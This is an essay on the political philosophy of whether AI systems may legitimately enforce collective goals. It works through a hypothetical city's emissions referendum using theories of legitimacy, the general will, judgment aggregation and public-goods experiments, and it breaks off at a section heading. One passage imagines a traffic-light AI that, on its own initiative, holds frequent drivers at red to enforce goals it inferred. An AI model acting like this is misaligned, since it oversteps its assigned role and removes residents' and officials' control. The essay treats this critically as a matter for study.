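# Whether an AI system may legitimately enforce collective goals on a society

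## The question, and what enforcement, goals and legitimacy mean

AI enforcement of collective goals means using an artificial intelligence system to hold the members of a society to an aim that the society has adopted. A collective goal is an aim that belongs to a group as a whole, such as a country's target for carbon emissions, and some members of the group may not share it. Societies often adopt such goals and then do too little to reach them. An AI enforcer, meaning an AI system that secures compliance with a rule or an aim, might correct this. Whether it could have the right to do so is a question for political philosophy, which has long asked who may compel whom and on what grounds, but has usually assumed that the enforcers are people.

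### A city that votes to drive less

The residents of an imaginary city of one million people own 500,000 cars. The average car covers 10,000 kilometres a year and emits 200 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, so the cars emit one million tonnes a year. In a referendum, 300,000 residents vote to halve these emissions by 2035 and 200,000 vote against. The rest are too young to vote or choose not to. Three years later, emissions have fallen by 4 per cent. The council then considers a proposal to let an AI system log every car trip, calculate each driver's emissions and penalise anyone who drives too much.

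The voters chose a goal, but nobody has yet settled what "too much" is. Before the goal can be enforced, someone must specify it, that is, turn it into rules or numbers that apply to particular people. The referendum did not decide between the possible rules, which affect people differently. Halving leaves 500,000 tonnes to share out. An equal share per car is one tonne, or 5,000 kilometres in the average car. An equal share per resident is half a tonne, so a family of five with one car gets 2.5 tonnes instead of one. A nurse who lives 20 kilometres from her hospital and works 230 shifts a year drives 9,200 kilometres commuting. If the limit is 5,000 kilometres per car, she exceeds it by 4,200. If the council counts exhaust emissions instead and she drives an electric car, she complies. She also complies if the council exempts people whose shifts end after the last bus.

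In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar describes engineers taking the same step when they build recommendation systems for online media. They choose a goal, then choose something measurable to stand in for it, which may be a poor proxy for what matters. Lazar also discusses COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that courts in several American jurisdictions have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The company's preference for one measure of fairness over another affects thousands of cases. An AI system that set the city's driving allowances would already have considerable power over the nurse, even if it left enforcement to traffic officers.

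### Five degrees of enforcement

Enforcement here means any way of securing compliance, which is broader than the everyday sense of fines and police. In the city, it could take five forms, each usually putting more pressure on drivers than the one before.

- Monitoring: the system records trips and does nothing further. Drivers who know about the record may cut back anyway, and Lazar counts surveillance as a harm in itself, one that automation makes cheap.
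- Reminding: at the end of June the nurse receives a message that she has used 92 per cent of her 5,000 kilometres.
- Steering choices: the city's travel app lists the train first and puts the driving route two screens further down. Software can fit this kind of steering to each person and refine it by constant experiment, a practice that the legal scholar Karen Yeung has named "hypernudging".
- Penalising: the system charges 50 cents for each kilometre over the allowance, which costs the nurse 2,100 euros a year.
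- Making a breach impossible: once a car has covered 5,000 kilometres, it does not start. For the nurse that day comes in the middle of July.

Automating enforcement raises the expected penalty even when the fine stays the same. Suppose that the fine for a breach is 100 euros and that traffic officers catch one breach in twenty. The expected cost of a breach is then 5 euros. A system that catches every breach raises it to 100 euros, which the officers could have matched only with a fine of 2,000 euros. Lazar makes the general point that a more certain penalty affects people's decisions just as a more severe one does. A council that says it is only automating its existing fines may in effect be multiplying them by twenty.

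Penalising a breach differs in kind from making it impossible. A driver who faces a penalty can still decide that a trip is worth it, take a sick child to hospital at kilometre 5,001, and dispute the penalty afterwards. A locked ignition removes that choice. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls governing by making breaches impossible "technological management", and Lazar's examples include software that disables a leased car when the driver misses a payment. The five degrees are only roughly ordered, though, because a ruinous fine can constrain people more than a barrier that closes one street for an hour.

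### Instrument, delegate or self-appointed enforcer

Enforcement by an AI system varies in who decides on it, as well as in how much it presses on people. As an instrument, the system applies rules that officials have fixed. The council sets the 5,000-kilometre allowance and the 50-cent charge, and the software counts the kilometres and calculates what is owed. As a delegate, the system has discretion. The council might tell it to bring emissions down to 500,000 tonnes by 2035 and let it set allowances, decide requests for exemption and adjust the charge every month. A self-appointed enforcer acts on its own initiative. For example, an AI system that the city uses only to time its traffic lights might begin to hold frequent drivers at red because it has inferred from the referendum that residents want less driving.

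Lazar offers a test for who holds power in such cases. If a system runs pre-programmed rules, or if the people who design or deploy it keep effective control, then those people hold the power and the system is their tool. If its behaviour comes from its own learning, and it operates at a speed and scale beyond their effective control, then perhaps the system itself exercises power. To do so, it must be able to affect people substantially, be able to act otherwise, and be free of another agent's effective control. It does not have to be conscious or morally responsible.

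By this test, the official description of a role can mislead. Suppose the delegate rules on 40,000 pleas for exemption a month and the council's staff read fifty of them. The council is officially in charge, but the outcome of the nurse's case depends on a system that hardly anyone checks. The description of an instrument can also become misleading if the "emissions" it multiplies by 50 cents come from a statistical model that no official understands.

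The AI's role and the degree of enforcement also vary independently. An AI acting as the council's instrument may lock ignitions, while a self-appointed enforcer may only send reminders. The first case mainly raises the familiar question of whether the council has the right to lock people's cars. In the second, there is no council decision to examine, however mild the AI's methods.

### Legitimacy, and three things that resemble it

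Legitimacy is the right to exercise power over others. *Legitimacy*, in the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy, treats it as a ruling organisation's standing to exercise its authority and power, and counts local municipalities as well as states among such organisations. Normally the organisation that issues directives also enforces them. An AI enforcer, unless it is purely an instrument, would take over part of that organisation's role.

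Substantive justification means good reasons for what a power is used to do, whoever uses it. A use of power can be justified in this sense even when the person using it has no authority to do so. Suppose a city votes to cut emissions, and a programmer breaks into its traffic system and retimes the lights so that emissions drop by a tenth and nobody arrives late. The city gets what it voted for and no one is worse off. But she has no right to run the lights, no one owes her obedience, and no one thinks she is entitled to run them, because no one knows she is doing it.

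Lazar gives a real example with the same structure. During the COVID-19 pandemic, contact-tracing apps could work properly on most phones only through a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple had developed. The two companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not support health authorities' manual tracing. Lazar sets aside whether this was the right balance but objects that two companies made a decision that belonged to public health authorities in a democracy. He therefore asks three questions about any power: what it is for, how its holders exercise it, and who they are. The "how" includes treating like cases alike, giving people reasons they can understand, and letting them contest decisions. Legitimacy, as defined here, covers both the "how" and the "who".

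Lazar argues that good results are not enough to make power legitimate, because the power of some people over others raises objections whatever its purpose. It threatens individual freedom, places some people above others, and takes away people's ability to shape the life they share. He allows that a great enough good might override these objections. In the city, then, someone who thinks climate change is an emergency may accept an enforcer while admitting that it has no right to rule. But the objections remain even when they are overridden, so the person whose car will not start still has a complaint.

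Philosophers disagree about whether an institution can be just but illegitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate but unjust, but that just institutions are always legitimate. Philip Pettit accepts that legitimate institutions can be unjust, but he also thinks a state is illegitimate if it imposes a just order in an improper way. The case for worrying about a well-behaved AI enforcer is easier to state in Pettit's terms.

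Authority is the right to give directives that others have a duty to follow. According to the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2014), a legitimate government may make rules and enforce them by coercion, while an authoritative one is owed obedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) uses the example of a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A state with the power to impose duties creates a duty to keep to the limit and a further duty not to obstruct its enforcement. A state with only a liberty to enforce could fine speeding drivers without wronging them, but the drivers would have no duty to slow down merely because it had told them to. On most accounts, the duty comes from the directive's source and does not depend on its content, so a legitimate authority can bind people to a rule that is not the best one available.

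The council can have legitimacy without authority if the law gives it the right to alter roads but leaves all orders to drivers to the regional government. Suppose the council votes, following the proper procedure, to close a bridge with bollards. The closure turns out to be pointless, because drivers take a longer detour and emissions rise, and most residents wrongly suspect that the mayor faked the vote. The council still had the right to close the bridge, but it gave drivers no order to obey.

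The reverse case, authority without legitimacy, is harder to construct, because giving someone a binding order is arguably already an exercise of power. It becomes possible if legitimacy means specifically the right to compel. For example, ten commuters promise to follow a car-sharing rota that one of them draws up. Her rota binds them, though she may not fine them or take their keys. If she later draws up a senseless rota, when the others have forgotten their promise and think she has no say, they still have a duty to follow it, at least within the limits of what they promised.

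Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, hold that legitimate political authority always brings a duty to obey. Others reply that this would rule out, by definition, justified civil disobedience against a legitimate government. The dispute affects what each degree of enforcement requires, because an enforcer that works through notices and instructions relies on drivers having a duty to comply, while an ignition lock works whether or not they have one. Defenders of the lock therefore need to show a right to use power, but may not need to show authority.

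Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a power is rightful. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" in roughly this sense to explain why some regimes last, and many social scientists still do. People can also hold this belief when the power is not rightful and does not advance a collective goal. Suppose a fraudster posts penalty notices under the city's seal for trips that never took place, and residents pay because they think the council issued them. The fraudster has no right to the money, and collecting it does nothing to reduce emissions. For the same reason, a survey in which 70 per cent of residents approved of the AI enforcer would measure belief. The result might be evidence about whether the enforcer is rightful, for instance if residents had studied how it works, but it could not settle that question.

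### What governments have automated so far

Parts of enforcement are already automated. The US Department of Homeland Security has used software called ATLAS to scan more than 16.5 million records of naturalised citizens, and the software flagged about 124,000 for officers to review. American courts use predictive programs such as COMPAS in decisions about pre-trial detention, sentencing and parole. Australia's Robodebt scheme went further and raised debts against welfare recipients by automated calculation. In each case officials or legislators set the aim, and software did some of the work of finding people or deciding what should happen to them.

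No society is known to have given an AI system general authority over its goals, though one may have. This finding rests heavily on Albania, whose government has used the grandest title. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama made Diella, a chatbot that helped citizens with online services, a "minister" charged with keeping corruption out of public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Parliament passed the cabinet's programme with 82 votes out of 140 while the opposition boycotted the vote, Fortune (2025) reported. Even Diella's formal role was narrow, and AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* points out that it has no part in proposing policy.

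A year later, Diella's role in tenders remained unclear, and the head of the public procurement agency described the project as still in development, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). The government had never named a particular person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions, although the decree of September 2025 gave Rama direct responsibility for the system, as Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported. The opposition has taken the question to the Constitutional Court. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), but ABC Color found no sign that anyone had used Diella itself for this.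 In November 2026 Rama announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, and promised that anyone with doubts could check the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. So far Albania has given an AI system a title and a planned task, but people still choose the goals.

### What a full defence has to establish

Someone who wants to show that the city's AI enforcer would be legitimate needs four premises.

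1. The goal is the society's own.
2. Enforcement of that goal is warranted, in the degree proposed.
3. The AI system may do the enforcing, in the role proposed.
4. The people subject to the enforcer keep control of it.

A critic can reject any one of these and accept the rest. She may doubt that the goal is the city's, because the 300,000 people who voted for the target are fewer than a third of the residents. Or she may accept the goal but deny that it warrants compulsion; a vote to make the city friendlier, for example, would not give it the right to fine people for being rude. Or she may accept penalties for excess driving but insist that human officers impose them, because a driver should be able to plead with someone who can understand the plea.

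The qualifications about degree and role matter because an argument for the mild version of a proposal does not justify the harsh one. Reasons that support monthly reminders from an instrument of the council may be far too weak to justify a delegate that locks ignitions. Defenders of a self-appointed enforcer cannot cite any grant of power, so they would have to base its right to enforce on something else, perhaps the quality of its judgement.

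Control is also the premise that can stop being true over time. The city could satisfy the other three when it switches the system on and still lose control ten years later, when the officers who used to do the work have retired and nobody at the town hall knows how to run the roads without it.

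## When a goal is a society's own

The defence of the city's AI enforcer assumes that halving car emissions is the city's own goal. Philosophers disagree about what makes an aim belong to a group, and so about what the 200,000 residents who voted against the target owe to the 300,000 who voted for it. A collective goal might be the sum of what individuals want, what Rousseau called the general will, something the members have jointly committed to, or whatever results from a procedure they have agreed to use.

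### Adding up what individuals want

The simplest account treats a collective goal as a summary of individual preferences. The city wants lower emissions in the sense that more of its voters want them than don't. But the result depends on how the preferences are added up. Suppose each supporter would pay 50 euros a year to keep the target, and each opponent would pay 100 euros a year to be rid of it. The target has a majority of 100,000 voters, but its supporters would pay 15 million euros in total and its opponents 20 million. The preferences alone do not settle whether an AI enforcer should count voters or money.

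This account also gives a dissenter little reason to comply. Many people want her to drive less, but a duty to do so needs some further basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* finds the usual candidates, agreement, gratitude, fair play and utility, in Plato's *Crito*, where Socrates considers whether he may escape from prison. A nurse who voted against the target might owe it to her neighbours to cut back because they have done so and she breathes the cleaner air. In that case her duty comes from fair play, and she would have it even if nobody had called the target the city's goal.

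### The general will

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau distinguished the general will, which aims at the common interest, from the will of all, which is only a sum of private interests. A car dealer who votes against the target to protect his sales adds to the will of all, as does a bicycle dealer who votes for it to increase hers. He thought these opposed interests would cancel out, leaving the general will, if citizens were well informed and each made up their own mind. If large factions formed, the interests would no longer cancel, and the majority might express only what the biggest faction wanted.

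Rousseau held that voters are answering a question about the common interest, and that someone who loses the vote was mistaken about the answer. By living in the state, he argued, she has agreed to accept majority decisions. He thought that as a citizen she wants the common good, even if as a private person she would rather keep driving, so making her comply does not take away her freedom. He therefore made the notorious remark that anyone who refuses to obey the general will is "forced to be free".

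Of the four accounts, this one gives dissenters the strongest duty, but Rousseau himself says it holds only if the majority still has the qualities of the general will. A count of 300,000 to 200,000 cannot show whether it does, because the same totals could come from voters thinking about the climate or from residents of the centre, who seldom drive, outvoting the suburbs. Rousseau also wanted graver questions to require a vote closer to unanimity, and urgent ones to require only a small majority. If climate change is both grave and urgent, he gives no clear guidance on whether 60 per cent is enough.

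Rousseau's account also limits what the city could hand over to an AI system. He held that a people can transmit its power but not its will. It may say that it now wants what a ruler wants, but it cannot commit to wanting whatever he wants tomorrow. The city could therefore let a system apply a limit of 5,000 kilometres, but it could not promise to adopt whatever limit the system sets next year. The general will must also apply to everyone. A law may exempt all workers whose shifts end after the last bus, but it cannot exempt one nurse by name, because applying laws to particular people is the government's job. An AI that serves as an instrument fits this scheme much better than one that acts as a delegate and revises the rules.

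AI may also affect how citizens form their views. Tallent (2025), in *Rousseau's "General Will" and AI*, argues that automated systems controlled by a few large companies erode the general will, partly by putting public debate under private control. If most residents had learned about the target from feeds that one company's software selected, their votes would be weaker evidence of what they thought was good for the city.

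### Joint commitment

Suppose Marta and José are walking together and José wanders off without a word. Marta may demand that he come back, and rebuke him if he does not. According to the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, this is because they have a joint commitment. They have one because each has openly expressed readiness to be committed with the other to walking together, and both know this. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) holds that people who act together have obligations to one another and need the others' agreement to leave early. On her account, a collective goal is one that people have jointly committed themselves to pursuing as a body.

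Gilbert thinks that strangers can commit themselves in this way too. Lefkowitz's review of her 2006 book, *A Theory of Political Obligation*, lists the conditions she sets for large populations. The members must share an idea of the population they belong to, such as "people living on the island". They must all be ready to enter the commitment with all the others and have expressed that readiness, and this must be common knowledge.

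The referendum does not clearly meet these conditions. The 200,000 opponents expressed no readiness to pursue the target, and even supporters, voting in secret, may have expressed a wish rather than a commitment. Gilbert's theory offers a stronger argument that the opponents are bound, because she thinks members of a political society are jointly committed to upholding its governing institutions. If the city's residents are committed to letting referendums settle such matters, the opponents are bound as well. Gilbert accepts that whether residents have this commitment is an empirical question.

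Gilbert also holds that a joint commitment creates an obligation even when someone entered it under coercion, although other reasons may outweigh the obligation. In her example, a burglar named Carol holds Jack at gunpoint and makes him promise not to call the police. Jack is morally free to call them, but Gilbert thinks he still has some obligation to Carol. Lefkowitz replies that the promise explains why a rebuke from Carol would make sense, but gives Jack no reason to stay silent. If Lefkowitz is right, showing that residents are jointly committed does not establish a duty. Someone born in the city who cannot afford to move may have had little choice about joining the commitment.

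In Gilbert's account, the parties also owe these obligations to each other. The nurse's neighbours might have the standing to demand that she drive less. An AI system is not one of the neighbours, so it would need to get any such standing from them.

### The output of an agreed procedure

A goal may instead be the city's own because the city adopted it through its decision procedure. A dissenter then has to comply even if she never wanted the goal and was right about the common good. Her duty depends on the procedure having authority over her, for instance because it gave her an equal say and she would have expected the other side to accept the result if she had won.

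That duty covers only what was decided. The referendum was on halving emissions by 2035, so a driver who must respect the result does not yet have to accept an ignition lock. This makes the account easier to apply than the others, since anyone can look up what was on the ballot. But it leaves open who agreed to the procedure. Few residents chose the rules for referendums, and half of them did not vote in this one. When a procedure decides several connected questions, it may also produce answers that cannot all be acted on together.

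### The discursive dilemma

Suppose the council also asks the 500,000 people who voted in the referendum whether halving emissions requires fines and whether to impose them. The voters fall into three groups.

| | Voters | Halve emissions? | Halving requires fines? | Impose fines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 150,000 | yes | yes | yes |
| Group 2 | 150,000 | yes | no | no |
| Group 3 | 200,000 | no | yes | no |
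| Total saying yes | | 300,000 | 350,000 | 150,000 |

Each voter's views are consistent. Group 1 wants to halve emissions, thinks that only fines will achieve this, and accepts fines. Group 2 also wants to halve emissions, but expects better buses to be enough and rejects fines. Group 3 agrees with group 1 that halving emissions would take fines, and opposes both the target and the fines. Yet the majority views conflict, because most voters want to halve emissions (groups 1 and 2), most think that this requires fines (groups 1 and 3), and most reject fines (groups 2 and 3).

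*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) analyses this kind of problem, known as the discursive dilemma. An AI system told to enforce "the collective goal" would have to choose which majority to follow. If it reasons from the majority views on the two premises, it fines drivers against the wishes of 350,000 voters. If it follows the majority against fines, it must either drop a target that 300,000 voters support or pursue it by means that 350,000 voters think cannot work. Reasoning from the premises can even support a decision that everyone opposes. In List and Pettit's example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device works and that the loss is bearable, but each employee rejects one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice.

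Whether halving emissions requires fines is a question of fact, which an AI might answer better than voters can. If buses turned out to be enough, the conflict would disappear. If fines turned out to be necessary, group 2 would have to choose between the target and its opposition to fines. Support for halving emissions with fines could then be anywhere between 150,000 and 300,000 votes. The ballots do not record how group 2 would choose, so the council would have to ask again.

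The problem extends beyond majority voting. List and Pettit consider rules that work for every combination of consistent individual judgements, give each person equal weight, and treat all propositions alike. They prove that no such rule always yields collective judgements that are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.

A court with three judges shows why. A defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he breached it. One judge accepts both claims, another accepts only the contract and the third accepts only the breach. "There was a contract", "there was a breach" and "it is false that there were both" then have two supporters each. If the court's rule treats all judges alike and all propositions alike, the court must accept all three statements or reject all three. It can't consistently accept all three, because they contradict each other. If it rejects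 all three, completeness requires it to accept that there were both a contract and a breach, which contradicts its rejection of each.

Groups can get round the theorem by giving something up, for example by demanding a larger majority. With three propositions, accepting only what more than two-thirds of voters support guarantees that the accepted judgements are consistent. In the city, 70 per cent say that halving emissions requires fines and 70 per cent reject fines, so both judgements pass. The target has only 60 per cent support, so it does not pass. The two accepted judgements together imply that the city should not halve its emissions, even though most voters want it to.

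List and Pettit also discuss giving someone authority to settle such conflicts, perhaps subject to appeal. A delegate AI could be given this authority, but its judgement would then count for more than any resident's. Another option is to vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. This works if people agree on which propositions are the premises, but List and Pettit point out that there is no independent way to identify them. Group 1 reasons from the target to the fines, but someone certain that fines are wrong can reason from that to dropping the target.

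### What Arrow's theorem rules out

A more famous result is that majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose the council proposes three ways to share out the remaining emissions: equally per car, equally per resident, or by auction. A third of the voters rank them in that order. Another third prefer the per-resident share, then the auction, then the per-car share. The rest prefer the auction, then the per-car share, then the per-resident share. Two-thirds of voters therefore prefer the per-car share to the per-resident share, two-thirds prefer the per-resident share to the auction, and two-thirds prefer the auction to the per-car share. If the council holds a vote between two options and then a vote between the winner and the third, the third option always wins.

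The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule based on rankings can avoid every difficulty of this kind. His theorem applies when at least two people rank at least three options. It concerns rules that turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking, so that a group that ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

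- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the group's ranking.

*Judgment Aggregation* surveys the theory that grew out of the discursive dilemma and explains how Dietrich and List later used that theory to derive Arrow's theorem.

The theorem does not show that collective goals are impossible. It does not apply to the referendum, which had only two options. Even with more options, majority preferences need not form a cycle. If the options run from a mild limit to a strict one, and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from her favourite, majority voting gives a consistent ranking, at least with an odd number of voters. Some rules, such as those that award points for each place in a voter's ranking, give up the second condition. Others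 avoid the theorem by also using the strength of people's preferences, but then someone must decide how to compare that strength between people.

An AI system that worked only from residents' rankings would be a rule of the kind Arrow considered. Its designers would have to decide which of his conditions to drop, however much computing power the system had.

### Who picks the metric

The referendum did not say how to share out the city's emissions or how to measure them. Suppose half of the city's 500,000 cars become electric and everyone drives as far as before. Exhaust emissions fall from one million tonnes to 500,000, and the city reaches its target. If the council also counts emissions from generating the electricity, at an assumed 80 grams per kilometre, the electric cars add 200,000 tonnes. Emissions have then fallen by only 30 per cent, and an AI enforcer would have to keep pressing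 drivers to cut them. If the population grows by a fifth, halving emissions per resident would allow a total of 600,000 tonnes instead of 500,000.

The choice between such measures partly sets the goal because it determines what counts as success and who has to change. Choosing between tonnes and kilograms is merely technical because nobody gains or loses by it, but choosing between exhaust and total emissions affects owners of electric cars, and people who voted for the target may reasonably disagree about it. If an AI system or its supplier makes that choice, it decides something the voters left open. Officials have always had to fill in such details, so the problem is not new. But a council that wants to enforce the city's goal rather than its own version of it has reason to put the measure to a vote as well.

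### Values that nearly everyone shares

Societies may agree on more than their votes suggest. The policy scholar Barry Bozeman uses the term "public values" for near-consensus beliefs about citizens' rights and obligations, and about the principles governments should follow. In *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), John P. Nelson suggests basing AI policy on these values. He cites a survey by Bozeman of more than 2,000 US citizens, in which over 90 per cent supported free speech, religious freedom, equality between men and women, equal civil rights, physical liberty and protection from physical harm. More than 80 per cent supported the protection of minority interests, access to health care, economic opportunity and privacy.

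These figures do not show that 90 per cent of people share the whole list. If 90 per cent support each of six values, and different people reject each one, only 40 per cent accept all six. The real overlap is probably much larger, since people who accept one of these values tend to accept the others. The values can also conflict. A system that logs every trip might serve public health but reduce privacy. Nelson notes that everyone supports fairness in the abstract but that people disagree fiercely about what is fair in practice.

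Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, worries about "homogenizing" democracy, which looks for the values of the good majority and makes everyone live by them. He contrasts it with pluralist democracy, in which people with very different values share control without imposing one view of the good life. He imagines a town that is 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim, where residents vote on everything anyone builds and the Muslims would probably never get a mosque.

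Bozeman's list partly answers this worry because it includes freedom of religion and the protection of minorities. An enforcer that respected those values could not block the mosque. Masley also accepts democratic control over serious dangers to others, such as access to nuclear weapons, though he warns that people exaggerate such harms to control behaviour they dislike. Emissions harm others too, so his objection has more force against enforcing a way of life than against limiting pollution. Public values may be more useful for ruling out some forms of enforcement than for setting goals. Support for privacy is a reason not to log every trip, but a city cannot derive a target of halving its emissions by 2035 from the fact that people value health.

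### Agreement that an AI infers

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI could estimate humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. The AI would act where these wants converged and hold back where they conflicted. In the city, such a system might conclude that 80 per cent of residents would accept fines if they understood climate science, although only 30 per cent accept them now.

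The proposal relies on inferring what residents would agree to, but they have not actually agreed. If a neighbour takes your car because he correctly predicts that you would have lent it, he has still taken it without your permission. The residents have not expressed the readiness to bind themselves that Gilbert's account requires, and no procedure has produced a decision. Masley's criticism of democrats who rely on what people would believe "if they could be led to the light" also applies. The proposal still has some appeal for anyone who thinks a collective goal is a sum of preferences, since well-informed preferences may be a better guide to what is good for people than ignorant ones.

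There is also a risk of mistaking conflicting interests for ignorance. In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) criticises research on AI ethics for implicitly treating moral mistakes as gaps in knowledge that more data would correct. The nurse may understand climate science well and still object to paying for a commute she cannot avoid.

A gentler method is to let people speak for themselves. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about the values that should guide AI responses to three divisive questions, including a request for advice about abortion. Participants then judged which values were wiser in each situation. Afterwards 89 per cent said the result was fair, even if their own value had not been voted the wisest. This figure measures perceived legitimacy, and it concerns how a chatbot should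 give advice, which is a much smaller matter than fining people.

Doctors sometimes act on what an unconscious patient would have wanted because the patient cannot answer, but the city can ask its residents. If an AI system infers that residents would accept fines once they had heard the arguments, it can present the arguments and the council can hold a vote. If residents still refuse, defenders of the inference might say that they have not reflected for long enough, but that reply would mean no vote could ever count against the inference.

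## The argument from problems that people cannot solve by acting separately

Even if halving car emissions is the city's own goal, it does not follow that anyone may force residents to pursue it. The strongest argument that someone may do so starts from the drivers' own interests. Suppose that driving 5,000 fewer kilometres a year costs a driver 300 euros in time and convenience, and that the resulting cleaner air and emptier roads are worth 1,000 euros, spread equally over the city's million residents. Her share is a tenth of a cent, so if she thinks only of herself, she will not cut back. But if all 500,000 car owners cut back, each resident gains 500 euros, and each owner ends up 200 euros better off. She therefore has reason to vote for a rule that compels everyone to cut back, including her, even if she would not do so alone.

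Thomas Hobbes made this kind of argument in *Leviathan* (1651). He thought that people without a government would be better off keeping the peace than fighting, but that whoever keeps an agreement first has no assurance that the others will follow. He wrote that covenants without the sword are "but words". People therefore have reason to agree to submit to a sovereign who can punish them enough to make breaking an agreement worse for them than keeping it. This part of the argument depends on the sovereign's strength, so it seems to apply to a machine as well. John Locke objected a few decades later that submitting to such a sovereign for protection from other people is like escaping from polecats and foxes by putting oneself in the power of a lion, which no sensible person would do.

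### The public-goods game

Economists study the problem with a simple game. In the version used in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), four players each have 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Every contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four players. A player who contributes *g* tokens when the group contributes *G* in total ends the round with 20 − *g* + 0.4*G*. Each contributed token therefore produces 1.6 tokens for the group, but the player who contributes it loses 0.6.

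| Other players who contribute everything | Earnings from contributing 20 | Earnings from contributing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 20 |
| one | 16 | 28 |
| two | 24 | 36 |
| three | 32 | 44 |

Each player earns 32 tokens if all four contribute everything, and 20 if nobody contributes. A lone free rider earns 44 while the other three get 24 each. Whatever the others do, contributing nothing earns a player 12 tokens more than contributing everything, so a penalty above 12 makes full contribution the better choice of the two. The enforcer also has to penalise partial withholding, because a player who put in a single token would otherwise escape the penalty and earn 43.4 when the others contribute everything. Charging more than 0.6 tokens for each token withheld makes full contribution the most profitable choice.

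All four players would gain from hiring an enforcer that costs each of them less than 12 tokens a round. In this sense, people can want to be compelled. But unlike the players, who have identical stakes, the city's drivers have different ones. If cutting back costs the nurse 800 euros because no bus runs after her shift, she loses a net 300 euros even when everyone complies. Unless the council compensates her out of other people's gains, she has no self-interested reason to want the rule.

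A driver who would gain from the rule has a reason to agree to it, but she may not have agreed. Hobbes derived the sovereign's right from a covenant, and the city cannot show that drivers made one merely by showing that they would benefit from doing so.

### What those who benefit owe

In 1955, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed a duty that does not depend on agreement. He argued that when people restrict their own freedom by following the rules of a joint undertaking, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. Philosophers call this the principle of fairness, and it underlies the duty of fair play that the nurse might owe to neighbours who have cut back.

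Robert Nozick replied in 1974 with the case of a neighbourhood that sets up a public address system, on which each resident in turn spends a day playing records and telling stories. Nozick thought a resident who had enjoyed the broadcasts could still refuse to take a turn, because giving people things they never asked for does not put them in your debt. John Rawls limited the duty to those who have willingly accepted the benefits, which would excuse most of the city's residents, since they receive clean air whether or not they accept it. George Klosko argued instead that benefits people cannot avoid may create duties if everyone needs them and they are worth the sacrifice they require. Clean air meets the first condition much better than music does, but it is doubtful that it meets the second for the nurse.

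The principle also requires people only to match restraint that others have already shown. Emissions in the city have fallen by only 4 per cent, so few drivers have shown any. An AI enforcer might bring about general compliance, and a duty of fairness might then arise, but that duty could not have justified the enforcement that produced it. Hart also held that people owe the duty to those who cooperate, so here too an AI enforcer would have to get its standing to enforce it from them.

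### What happens when players can punish

Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play the game for ten rounds with a chance to punish and ten without. After seeing what the others had contributed, a player could assign them punishment points. Each point removed a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. The first point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30. Players who cared only about money would never pay to punish, so standard theory predicted that nobody would contribute in either condition.

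In groups that stayed together, contributions in the last round averaged 3.2 tokens without punishment and 18.2 with it. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, so that punishers could not expect to gain if a target later contributed more, the averages were 1.9 and 12.3. In the stable groups, a player who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two-thirds of the round's earnings to punishment. Fehr and Gächter suggest that many people will contribute if others do, but hate contributing while others free-ride. The threat of punishment reassures these people that others will contribute, as well as deterring free-riding.

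Milder measures seem to achieve less. With the same payoffs, *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* found that fines sustained cooperation better over the long term than voiced disapproval did. Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025), in *From self-interest to collective action*, found that setting a low default for how much people took from a shared resource reduced what they took, but only for a while.

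Higher contributions do not always leave people better off. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 7,100 people who played the game under 360 sets of conditions, which varied such things as group size and the price of punishing. In the first wave, the option to punish raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players held, but group earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63 on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 that everyone contributes everything. In a second wave, the drop in earnings was smaller, from 0.72 to 0.68, and could be due to chance. Depending on the conditions, punishment cut earnings by up to 44 per cent or raised them by up to 43 per cent. The best predictor of its effect was whether players could talk to one another.

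Part of the loss comes from the design of these games, in which punishing destroys money on both sides. A fine only transfers money, and the council could return the proceeds to residents, so a cheap automated enforcer might avoid much of the waste. Central enforcement may also protect generous contributors. Players sometimes punish them, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment, but Fehr and others later found that this almost disappeared when judges decided the sanctions. However, a council that counts only tonnes of carbon dioxide would not notice if its penalties cost residents more than the cleaner air was worth.

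### Choosing to live under sanctions

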